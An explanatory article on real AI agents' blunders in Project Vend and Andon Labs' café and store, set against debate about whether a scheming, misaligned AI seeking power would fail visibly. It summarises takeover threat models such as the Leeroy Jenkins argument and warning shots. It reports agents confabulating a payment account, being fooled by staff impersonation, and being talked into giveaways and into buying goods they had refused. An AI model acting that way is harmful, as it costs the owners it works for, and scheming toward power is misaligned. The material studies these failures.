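# Real-world blunders of AI agents caused by missing situational knowledge

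## What agents know about their situation, and why their blunders matter

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, having learned from a very large body of writing how text tends to continue. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and acts on the results. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) defines agents in much the same way and lists some common types. Coding agents run commands on computers, personal assistants send and delete mail, browser agents fill in web forms, and wallet agents sign transfers of money. Some agents run small businesses. The best-known case is Project Vend, in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office in 2025.

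AI agents sometimes take actions that look sensible but are based on false assumptions about the place, people or systems they are dealing with. These mistakes cost money, and in software they can destroy data. They are also relevant to a dispute about catastrophic risk from AI, because some writers expect this kind of ignorance to make a dangerous AI blunder early, while people can still respond.

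### How an agent works

The model at the centre of an agent only turns text into text. Everything engineers build around it is called the scaffold: the instructions, tools, memory, any checks on the agent's actions, and sometimes other agents that share the work.

The model and scaffold run in a loop. The scaffold assembles a text called the context, which holds the instructions, the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model reads the context and produces either a message or a tool call. A tool call is a short text in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in its settings, for instance to search the web for oat milk wholesalers or to set the price of an item to $2.50. Ordinary software in the scaffold picks out the call, runs it and adds the result to the end of the context. The model then reads the updated context and chooses the next step. The loop stops when the model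 produces a final message instead of a tool call, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost.

So the model receives only text about the shop, and in some systems images. From one turn of the loop to the next, it keeps only what the scaffold puts back in its context. An agent that ordered forty crates this morning can take the order into account only if some trace of it is still there.

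Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can take into account at one time, and an agent that works for weeks produces far more than will fit. The scaffold then has to drop old entries, summarize them, or let the agent save notes and look them up later. Anthropic gave its shopkeeper agent note-taking tools because the shop's full history would not have fit in the window.

### Where situational knowledge comes from

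Situational knowledge means facts about the particular place, people, systems and history an agent works with. An agent may know that fridges keep milk cold, which is general knowledge, without knowing that the fridge in front of it stopped working on Friday, which is situational. An agent has five sources for such facts, and any of them can fail: its training data, its instructions, the results of its tools, its saved notes and what people tell it.

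Agents learn the least about their situation from training data, which rarely mentions a particular café's suppliers or a particular firm's servers and so lacks most of what they need. The information it does contain goes out of date as prices move and people change jobs, and a model whose scaffold doesn't give it the date may assume it is still the year its training data ended. Some of the data was false to begin with. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add a deeper problem, which is that much of what an organisation knows is tacit. Nobody has written it down, so a model can't learn it by reading.

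People write instructions before the work starts and leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. The instructions then stay the same while the business changes. Instructions can also be wrong from the start. Anthropic told the AI agent running its shop that it was using email, but its messages to customers went through Slack, a workplace chat program. The agent also did not learn that its wholesaler was Andon Labs, the AI safety company that helped run the experiment.

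Tools return only what the agent requests, though their results seem more reliable because they come from live systems. If the agent never checks the fridge's thermometer, or the fridge has none, it doesn't learn the temperature. A stock count from before the lunchtime rush is out of date by two o'clock. A tool may also report success when it has only accepted a request, or return data from a test copy of a system that the agent mistakes for the real one.

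Saved notes carry forward an agent's earlier conclusions, including its mistakes. The notes may lack the information the agent needs, or contain outdated information, such as an old bank balance. If the agent wrote down a guess without recording where it came from, it may later treat the guess as fact.

The remaining source is people, who can tell an agent things that no file contains. But they also forget to mention things, pass on outdated information, joke and lie, and an agent that deals with them through typed messages has little evidence of which they are doing.

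No part of an agent's loop reliably detects missing information. A language model can write plausible text whether or not its context contains the fact it needs, so an agent that hasn't been given a delivery address may make up one that looks right. Saying that the agent "believes" the address means only that it acts as though the address were correct, and implies nothing about whether it has an inner life.

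### What counts as a situational blunder

A situational blunder is a harmful or wasteful action that an agent takes because it has a false or missing belief about its situation. Suppose an agent orders supplies for a café. The café's fridge breaks down on Friday afternoon, and the manager tells the barista, but nobody tells the agent. That evening, the agent correctly works out how much milk the café sells, how long milk keeps and which dairy is cheapest. It then buys sixty litres of fresh milk, which spoils because the fridge is broken.

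The mistake is situational because the same order would have been a good one in the café next door. If the agent had sent the milk to an open shelf, believing that fresh milk keeps for a week at room temperature, the order would have been wrong in any café. That would be an error of general knowledge, which better training could fix, but training could not have taught the agent that this café's fridge was broken. It might have made the agent more likely to ask, so the line between missing knowledge and poor judgement is not always sharp. The words "rests on" also exclude mistakes with other causes. If the agent had read that the fridge was broken and bought the milk anyway to please a salesman, the mistake would not rest on missing knowledge.

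Harm of this general type is common among publicly reported incidents. Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, counting only events in which an agent acted through a tool and the action either caused harm or served an attacker. Seventy-two had caused real-world harm, and 62 of those involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a database that the test system shared with the live website. These are reported incidents, so the proportion may not hold for all the harm that agents cause.

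### The optimist claim

Narayanan and Kapoor call an AI misaligned when it acts against the intent of its developer or user. The worry about catastrophe centres on a misaligned planner, a hypothetical AI that pursues aims its overseers would reject and chooses its actions to achieve them. It might, for example, gather money and computing power in secret until nobody could switch it off. The optimist claim is that gaps in knowledge would make such an AI's early plans fail visibly, giving people warning. Set out as an argument, it has four steps:

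1. Plans in the world need particular facts that intelligence alone cannot supply.
2. AIs will lack many of these facts.
3. A misaligned planner would act despite the gaps.
4. People would see the resulting failures, and understand them, in time.

Blunders by today's agents bear directly on step 2, because they show which facts the agents lack, and on step 4, because somebody has to notice the blunders. They bear on step 3 only by analogy, because the café agent was trying to do its job.

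The steps come from different writers, several of whom were addressing other questions, and "optimist" describes the claim more than the writers. Katja Grace, for example, supports parts of the first two steps but still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) make the mathematical case for step 1 in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They imagine a superintelligence with any amount of computing power, memory and reasoning ability, limited only by the laws of physics. It still could not predict a chaotic system for long, because small errors grow exponentially. In the simplest model, an error of size ε in the starting measurements becomes roughly ε·e^(λt) after time t, where λ is the rate of growth. If a forecast is useless once the error reaches size Δ, the forecast lasts until t = (1/λ)·ln(Δ/ε). Measuring ten times more precisely therefore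 extends the forecast by a fixed (ln 10)/λ, however precise the measurements already were. Weather simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson think some important human behaviour is probably unpredictable in the same way, which would make people harder to manipulate. Their argument is about predicting the future, though, and doesn't apply to facts like the current state of a café's fridge, which is not chaotic and which the barista already knows.

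In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticizes the idea that a sufficiently clever mind can solve problems just by thinking about them, which he calls "thinkism." He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because that takes experiments on living things, and those can't go faster than the cells do. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly was arguing against the prediction that a superhuman AI would transform technology within days, but a plan for seizing power would face the same delay if it depended on an untested fact.

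In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor apply step 1 to individual firms. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered its games in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed over two decades because they had to learn on real roads, where errors can cause serious harm. Because so much organisational knowledge is tacit, Narayanan and Kapoor expect this slow learning to recur in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation.

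Grace is more tentative in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She describes a world where schemes can become only slightly more complicated than today's before uncertainty overwhelms the planning. She says we might see this if there turned out to be little room for improvement above human ability, but she guesses there is a lot.

Her essay also gives the most direct support for step 2. People inherit information by copying habits and customs, by learning from one another in person, and through objects. A factory's owner benefits from all the thinking that went into building it, even if nobody could write that thinking down. An AI that learned from the internet might lack all this. Grace then withdraws much of this point, because she thinks AIs could probably draw on the same sources if people let them. Her best guess is that they will extract information from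 humanity's stock more easily than people do.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a stronger reason for step 2, though in a passage about criminals who misuse AI. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because that information is in the software that combines the email with the other pieces. Giving the model far more information about its users would break the security principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access its task requires. On this account, some of an agent's ignorance is deliberate, and good practice would preserve it.

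*The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024), gives the fullest defence of step 3. It is named after a video-game player who charges in before his team is ready. The post argues that a scheming AI has to estimate when it is strong enough to win, but cannot learn many of the quantities involved without large experiments, which risk exposing it. The AI also cannot wait indefinitely, because its owners may shut it down or a rival AI may act first. The first attack therefore comes from whichever schemer most underestimates how hard it is to win.

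titotal illustrates the size of the effect with a toy model in which a thousand AIs each guess how many years of preparation they need for an 80 per cent chance of victory. The right answer is ten, and the guesses follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of two years. Most guesses are decent, but the lowest of the thousand usually falls about three standard deviations below the average, and in titotal's simulations the first attack most often came at about 3.8 years. With only ten AIs, it came at about 7.5 years. With three, the first attacker had a fair chance of being ready. titotal calls all this speculation and accepts that a very sudden leap in AI ability would break the chain of reasoning. Some AIs might also hold back until victory was nearly certain, but titotal sees no reason to expect that of every one.

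In a related argument, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel holds that having good values is easier than faking them, because a web of lies quickly becomes hard to maintain. Stuart Armstrong and a co-author, who describe the argument to rebut it, use the term "sordid stumble" for the outcome it predicts, in which an AI with bad values gives itself away before it knows enough about people to deceive them well.

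Narayanan and Kapoor base step 4 on how organisations adopt technology. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusts it with an important decision. titotal bases the step on public alarm. The September 11 attacks changed airport security for decades, and Chernobyl held back nuclear power, so an AI that deliberately killed people would provoke a drastic response even if its larger plan was hopeless. A well-meaning AI that killed people by mistake might have the same effect, since outsiders would struggle to tell whether the killing was deliberate. Clara Collier argues in *More Was Possible* (2025) that the step depends on the pace of progress. If AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, people get more than one attempt at controlling it and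 can learn from failed attempts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they write that an AI able to do this would not make clumsy mistakes that leave people time to stop it. They expect that any visible disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and that people might dismiss it or draw the wrong lesson from it.

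## Shops and cafés run by agents

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and Andon Labs put agents in charge of an office shop, a café and a boutique, and publicly described many of the agents' mistakes. Running a shop takes a lot of situational knowledge, such as what each item cost, what people nearby charge for it, who is working on Tuesday and what the kitchen can cook. The three businesses therefore test step 2 of the optimist claim, that AIs will lack many of the facts their plans need. They also show where an agent could have found each missing fact, which matters because an agent that can look something up need not stay ignorant of it for long.

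### Project Vend

Project Vend followed from Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. The company wanted to know when AI systems would be able to acquire resources in the real world on their own, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of an Andon Labs post. Early models struggled even in the simulation. Claude Sonnet 3.5 once tried to contact the FBI after concluding that somebody had hacked its bank account.

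Next, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, with Anthropic's employees as its customers. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius to distinguish it from other uses of the model.

Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes part of the agent's instructions. Under these instructions, the agent owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking it with popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The instructions also included the capacities of the machine and the stockroom, with a warning against ordering much more than they could hold.

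The agent could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers over Slack and change prices at the checkout. It could also order stock and ask for physical help by email, and Andon Labs employees occasionally came to the office to fill the shelves. None of the agent's tools let it see the room where the fridge stood.

The agent's email tool could not send real email, and Andon Labs was secretly acting as the wholesaler, so the agent was wrong about its supply chain from the first day. This seems to have done little damage to the business, because the goods it ordered still arrived. The errors that lost money came from more ordinary gaps in its knowledge.

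The agent did parts of the job well. When a customer asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It kept track of its stock and reordered when items ran low. After an employee suggested taking advance orders for unusual items, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service to do this. It also refused requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances.

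The simplest fact the agent lacked was where customers should send their money. The shop took payments through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time the agent told customers to pay into an account it had made up. This is an example of confabulation, in which a model states an invented detail as fact with no sign of intent to deceive. The real account name was private to the project, so the agent could not have found it by searching the web, but it could have asked Andon Labs and saved the answer in its notes. Customers had no obvious reason to doubt the account, because an invented account name looks much like a real one.

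Anthropic reports that the shop's value dropped most steeply when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. An employee had asked, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and other customers began ordering "specialty metal items" too. The agent offered prices without doing any research, and some were below cost.

The missing fact was the cost of a cube, which the agent could have found by searching the web or asking its wholesaler for a quote before naming a price. Once it had bought the cubes, the cost must have been in its records, at least in an order message, but it may not have been in the context when the agent set a price. Anthropic later changed the inventory system so that the agent could always see what it had paid for each item, which suggests that Anthropic saw the problem the same way.

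The agent also charged $3.00 for a can of Coke Zero, although an employee fridge next to the shop held the same drink for free. It had no tool that could show it the fridge and could not have found out through a web search, so only people in the office could tell it. A customer did, and pointed out how foolish the price was, but the agent left it unchanged. The agent may have first set the price because it didn't know about the free drinks. Keeping the price after the customer's message does not meet the definition of a situational blunder, because by then the agent had the information.

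The fourth error was a missed sale. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online in the United States for $15. The agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind when deciding what to stock. One search would have revealed the price and a possible profit of $85, before delivery, and the agent had already used the same tool to find Dutch chocolate milk. But a failure to recognise an opportunity explains the mistake better than ignorance of the price, because six cans of a soft drink almost never cost anything like $100, and a shopkeeper with only general knowledge would have looked into the offer.

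Anthropic wrote that it would not hire the agent to run a vending business. It blamed many of the mistakes on weak scaffolding and suggested clearer instructions, better search tools and software to keep track of customers. It also speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made the agent too quick to grant requests, including the many requests for discounts.

The agent had access to the facts it needed to avoid these four errors. Two of the missing prices were available through its search tool, its partners could have told it the account name, and a customer told it about the free drinks. With the account and the cubes, it answered when a careful shopkeeper would have checked first. The errors therefore support step 2 less strongly than they first appear to, because a model could fix this kind of ignorance by checking more often. In the project's second phase, Anthropic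 made the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a customer, and counted this among its most effective changes.

### Law and authority in the second phase

For the second phase, later in 2025, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shopkeeper's chief executive. By then the shop handled ordinary sales much better, but some of its remaining blunders concerned what the law allowed and what the agent had permission to do.

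Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how an engineer asked the shopkeeper for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price set in advance. The shopkeeper and a second agent, Seymour Cash, both supported the idea. Seymour Cash reported that it had researched two wholesalers, one of which quoted $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, and proposed fixing the price at $0.65 for 400 pounds, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If they cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop the difference.

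The agents had turned a request for onions into a bet on their price. Under these terms, the shop would not have handled any onions. At a January price of $0.80, it would have owed the engineer $60 (400 × $0.15), and at $0.50 the engineer would have owed the shop the same amount.

Another employee then told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans contracts of this kind, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan. The agents could have found the law through a web search, but they had researched only prices. They knew they needed a price because a contract has to name one, whereas nothing in the request suggested that there was a law specifically about onions.

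The case is a borderline example of missing situational knowledge. The contract would have been just as illegal in any other American office, so the law seems more like general knowledge than a fact about this shop. But whether the law applied depended on which country the shop was in. The second agent did not help catch the problem. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic observed that it had many of the same blind spots.

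The shopkeeper made several mistakes when an employee reported seeing people take items from the fridge without paying. It asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody had identified them and it had no way to trace them. It then offered the same employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that the agent had no authority to hire anybody and that the wage was well below California's minimum. The agent backed down, adding that the job would have needed the chief executive's approval anyway.

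The agent could not have found the thieves' names with any of its tools, but it could have asked Anthropic whether it was allowed to hire. It could also have looked up the minimum wage online, as long as it took into account that the shop was in California. The error depended on the shop's location, since the same offer would have been legal in states that apply the federal minimum of $7.25.

In both cases a colleague stopped the plan before anyone signed a contract or started work. That fits step 4 of the optimist claim, that people would notice failures in time, but the conditions were unusually good. The agents discussed their plans on Slack in front of employees of an AI company, many of whom were looking for flaws. In this phase the agent also couldn't pay for purchases itself, so it had to check with a human before buying anything.

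### The Stockholm café

In April 2026, Andon Labs moved on to businesses with premises, staff and customers from outside the company. It opened the Andon Café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make and serve the coffee and receive their instructions through Slack. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said Mona's instructions were simply to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details by itself.

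Mona handled much of the opening competently. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and set up accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. Fortune (2026) reports that, to hire a barista, it read the résumés, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers without human help.

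Permit offices and wholesalers' forms specify what information is required, so an agent that omits a fact usually gets the form back with a question. Ordering supplies has no such check, because a wholesaler will deliver eggs without asking whether the customer can cook them.

In the first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026), the staff told Mona they couldn't cook the eggs. Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

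This exchange contains two different errors. The order rested on a false belief about one particular kitchen, since many other cafés could have used the eggs. The baristas knew what equipment they had, and Mona could have asked them on Slack before ordering. The second error, the suggestion about the oven, came after the agent had learned about the stove. It showed a gap in general knowledge, because the agent was wrong about how eggs behave in such ovens in any kitchen.

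Mona made a similar mistake with tomatoes. Fresh ones were spoiling too quickly, so it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the café's fresh sandwiches. Canned tomatoes keep for a long time, but they were useless for fresh sandwiches, and no dish on the menu called for them. Mona knew what the tomatoes were for, so it seems to have lacked something like a cook's common sense about what belongs in a fresh sandwich, rather than a fact about the café.

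Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with only a handful of employees. It ordered too much bread on some days, and on others it missed the ordering deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

Hanna Petersson thought the model's limited context window might be the cause. She explained that Mona forgets placing an order once the record of it drops out of the window. An agent with this problem could buy gloves, then buy them again a week later because the first purchase was no longer in its context. It would be missing a fact about its own past actions, which it could probably have recovered by checking its messages to suppliers or asking a barista to look in the storeroom.

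Forgetting old orders explains the gloves and napkins better than the other mistakes. Mona ordered the eggs in the first week, and forgetting old orders would not make an agent think the café had a stove. It also doesn't explain the canned tomatoes, which were a response to a problem the agent remembered. A larger context window would therefore probably have prevented only some of the waste.

The staff noticed these mistakes because the goods arrived at their counter. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame". One of them, Kajetan Grzelczak, said of Mona that ordering "isn't really her strong suit", according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. The shelf could only show errors that produced an object, and not, for example, a supplier that Mona never contacted or a good price that it missed.

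The café's early finances were poor. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), based on Associated Press reporting from May, reports sales of more than $5,700 since the opening in mid-April. Less than $5,000 remained of the original budget, which Landymore puts at $21,000, so the café had used more than $16,000 of it in about four weeks.

Landymore blames the spending on needless supplies. They seem unlikely to be the main cause, because a few thousand gloves and napkins, some eggs and a stack of canned tomatoes would normally cost hundreds of dollars, not many thousands. Andon Labs pointed to the one-off expense of setting up a café, which is a more plausible explanation for such a new business. The balance sheet is therefore a poor measure of how much Mona's false beliefs cost, since a manager who made none of these mistakes might also have spent most of the budget by May.

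The café had not recovered by November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that the café records fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, Mona's tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, cost at least as much as the café takes in. Sales averaged roughly $200 a day in the first weeks. Ten purchases would have to average $20 each to match that, so sales have probably fallen since the spring.

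Weak demand is a different problem from the agent not knowing a fact about the kitchen. Some early visitors presumably came to see an AI-run café and had little reason to return. A human manager might also have struggled to keep the café busy, and there is no human-run café with a similar location and rent to compare it with.

### The San Francisco store

Andon Labs opened its other venture, Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district the same month. The company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and the goal of making a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked through email, a phone line and the store's security cameras. Unlike the office shopkeeper, it could see the room.

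The agent, Luna, made nearly all the decisions that turned an empty room into a shop. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* lists the concept, prices, stock, staff and a mural of the logo among what Luna chose or arranged. Luna found painters on Yelp and sent them an inquiry, according to the Andon Labs post quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. It also advertised jobs, held interviews and hired two people. When a reporter for Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) went there in April, the store looked like any other boutique, with attendants who greeted customers and restocked the shelves.

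KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported problems with the employees' schedules and large, unnecessary orders within two weeks of the opening. Missing information is a weak excuse for the scheduling mistakes, because Luna controlled the relevant facts or could ask two people about them.

The agent Luna's excessive orders, including the candles in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), are easier to excuse. A new shop has no sales history, so nobody could have told Luna how many candles it would sell on that street in April. Luna could have studied similar shops, but it still had to stock some candles and count how many sold. Kevin Kelly had this kind of fact in mind when he argued that thinking alone cannot replace experiments. Human shopkeepers face the same problem and usually start with small orders.

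Luna dealt well with unknown demand in one respect, by taking art on consignment. The artist leaves work in the shop and is paid only when it sells, so the shop loses little if it has guessed wrong. *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna wrote on the store's thirteenth day, lists these deals among the agent's achievements. It also mentions growing revenue, a new book club, broken tools and vendors who stopped replying. These are the agent's own claims about its performance. KTVU reported that Luna also expected to make a profit within three months, which the founders correctly thought unlikely.

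In the best-known episode at the store, Luna lost track of an attendance policy that it had created for the staff soon after the opening. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training over several months but took no action under the worker's contract.

In August, Andon Labs stepped in and asked Luna to look up the staff rules it had saved and to consider whether the worker still suited the job. Luna recommended ending the worker's employment, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Like everyone at the store, the worker was formally employed by Andon Labs, which guarantees the staff's pay and says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

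The scaffold had stored the policy in Luna's own files, and Luna could have retrieved it on any day of those months, but nothing prompted it to look. Saved notes help only if the agent searches them at the right time, and an agent that has forgotten a rule exists has no particular reason to search for it. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, describes the more general weakness as difficulty acting without a direct prompt.

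Forgetting the policy probably explains only part of the delay. Luna kept issuing warnings about the lateness, and most managers wouldn't need a written rule to see that being late for three-quarters of one's shifts is a serious problem. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. When the company asked whether the worker was still a good fit, it brought the forgotten policy back to Luna's attention and also suggested that dismissal was an option. This case doesn't show whether Luna would have made the same recommendation after only rereading its policy.

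No one outside the experiment could check the story closely. Most of what is publicly known about the dismissal comes from Andon Labs, which has reasons to tell it. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that the store has no clear purpose beyond marketing the company behind it. Such publicity is more likely to feature odd and funny mistakes, such as exploding eggs and forgotten rules, than dull ones, such as paying slightly too much for tote bags. The published incidents are therefore good evidence that these errors happen, but weak evidence of how often.

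Like the café, the store has struggled to make money. Luna had spent about $13,000 by around the end of April, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, and the store was still unprofitable in August. In September, Andon Labs acknowledged that both businesses were losing money and cited high rent and the cost of human staff. The company said the agents had become noticeably better with each new model and that it expected both businesses to become profitable eventually.

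Andon Labs made these remarks, which technews summarises, while opening its scaffold, Pion, to outsiders. Pion gives an agent lasting access to email, phone, banking and a web browser, and people on a waiting list can apply to hand the agent an existing business or an idea for a new one. Andon Labs wants to see how agents fail in many more trades than it could try alone. It concedes that large numbers of neglected businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that strong automatic monitoring has to come first. These businesses would not necessarily have staff like the baristas and shop attendants who caught many of the early mistakes.

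Luna has also changed models. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2 December 2026) shows a tablet on the store's counter that lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the agent's model. A button on the same screen reads $26,247.21. The figure has no label, but if it is the store's remaining balance, Luna has about a quarter of its original $100,000 left.

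## Misjudging customers, staff and impostors

Facts about people are harder for an agent to get and check than facts about goods. An agent can search the web for the price of a tungsten cube, but not for whether the customer asking for one is joking. The agent usually sees a typed message with a name beside it, and often can't confirm that the named person wrote it or that the writer has the authority they claim.

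A new human employee has much more information than an agent about the people they deal with. They can see a customer's face, hear colleagues laughing in the background and ask someone at the next desk whether a strange request is genuine. Within a week they know who the boss is and who plays pranks. An agent may begin a conversation knowing nothing about a customer it dealt with the day before.

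Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers the company's agents, which at the time ran seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The software that connected the agents to Slack showed them only each user's name. Some users copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and talked an agent into reselling Apple MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person still had to approve the final purchase.

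The agent falsely believed it was talking to a member of staff, but anybody who saw only a name would probably have believed the same. Agreeing to the price was a different kind of mistake. A new employee would have questioned a $5 laptop even if the real boss had proposed it, so the agent's willingness to yield mattered at least as much as its false belief. This difference matters for the optimist claim because only the false beliefs are evidence that AIs lack the facts their plans need.

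### Discounts and free goods

Anthropic reports that in the first phase of Project Vend, its employees tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. They talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and many other customers then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. The agent also gave away some items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

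One of the agent's discounts gave Anthropic employees 25 per cent off. An employee asked whether this was wise when 99 per cent of the customers worked at Anthropic. A staff discount normally costs a shop little because most customers don't qualify for it, but here nearly all of them did. The discount would wipe out the profit on anything marked up by a third or less, since an item bought for $3 and priced at $4 would sell for $3. The agent told the employee that this was an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

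A new employee would have noticed on the first morning that the shop was in Anthropic's office and that nearly all its customers worked there. The agent may have overlooked this when it introduced the discount. But after an employee pointed it out, the agent agreed, so ignorance of its customers does not explain why the codes came back. Forgetting may explain part of it, because Anthropic lists memory among the agent's main difficulties. The agent could also have consulted Andon Labs, which, according to its instructions from Anthropic, charged by the hour for physical work but would answer questions for free.

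In a more extreme case from the Andon Labs report, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" in which it sold everything for $1, including special orders, and agreed to supply a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold $50 of store credit for $1. One customer asked for a thousand of these credits, or $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit, so the customer paid nothing and had almost $49,000 left to spend.

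The agent mistakenly believed this customer was a partner investing in the business. Whatever his motives, the conversation contained all the numbers the agent needed to see that the deal was ruinous. When somebody asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent worked out that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 in return for $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

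Andon Labs found more generally that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped to counteract customers' demands. The reminder contains no new information about the customers, so its success suggests that the agent had mostly been giving in to them. One would expect this from a helpfulness disposition, a trained tendency to agree with and please whoever is asking.

In the second phase of Project Vend, the new chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, was supposed to stop the giveaways. Anthropic reports that discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. It attributes the drop in discounts partly to better prompts and partly to employees growing tired of asking. But Seymour Cash approved the shopkeeper's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of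 which cost the shop the full price of an item.

### The impostor chief executive

Before Seymour Cash had its name, the shopkeeper held a vote among Anthropic's staff on what to call the new chief executive. An employee, Mihir, suggested "Big Dawg". Another employee told the shopkeeper that their entire part of the organisation had voted for that name, and the shopkeeper accepted this without evidence. When the same employee then proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir", the shopkeeper announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The project's overseers had to take back control and give the job to Seymour Cash, as planned.

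The shopkeeper was wrong about how many people had voted and what the vote was for. It could have avoided the first mistake by asking each person to vote separately. A new employee might also have taken a colleague's word for a bloc vote on something so trivial, but would probably have doubted it if the colleague was visibly enjoying the exchange. Anyone who had sat through the discussion would have known that the vote was to choose a name, and a new employee would also have known that customers don't normally elect a shop's boss.

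The shopkeeper's willingness to yield explains this mistake less well than it explains the discounts. The shopkeeper was too quick to believe the claim about the votes, but in Anthropic's account nobody asked it to put Mihir in charge. It seems to have confused the name of the post with the person who held it. The mistake could have been expensive if it had lasted, because Seymour Cash later told the shopkeeper that all financial decisions needed the chief executive's approval. A customer serving as chief executive could have approved their own discounts.

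### The Wall Street Journal trial

In late 2025, Anthropic lent a vending machine to the technology columnist Joanna Stern and her colleagues at The Wall Street Journal and let them try to fool the AI agent running it, as Stern discussed in WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025). Anthropic wanted to see how the agent coped in a hostile setting that the company did not control, and had the reporters test the setups from both phases of Project Vend.

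Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that the events took place over three weeks. The agent started with $1,000 and took requests from staff over Slack. At first a person had to approve its orders, but later it could place orders of up to $80 on its own. Early on, it told one journalist that it would not order PlayStation 5s "under any conditions".

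The agent's resistance weakened after the Slack channel opened to about 70 journalists. Over about 140 messages, the investigative reporter Katherine Long persuaded it to hold an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", two hours in which everything in the machine was free. Another staff member then convinced it that charging for goods at any time was against the newspaper's policy, and prices dropped to zero. The agent also ordered wine, a live betta fish and the PlayStation 5 it had refused to buy.

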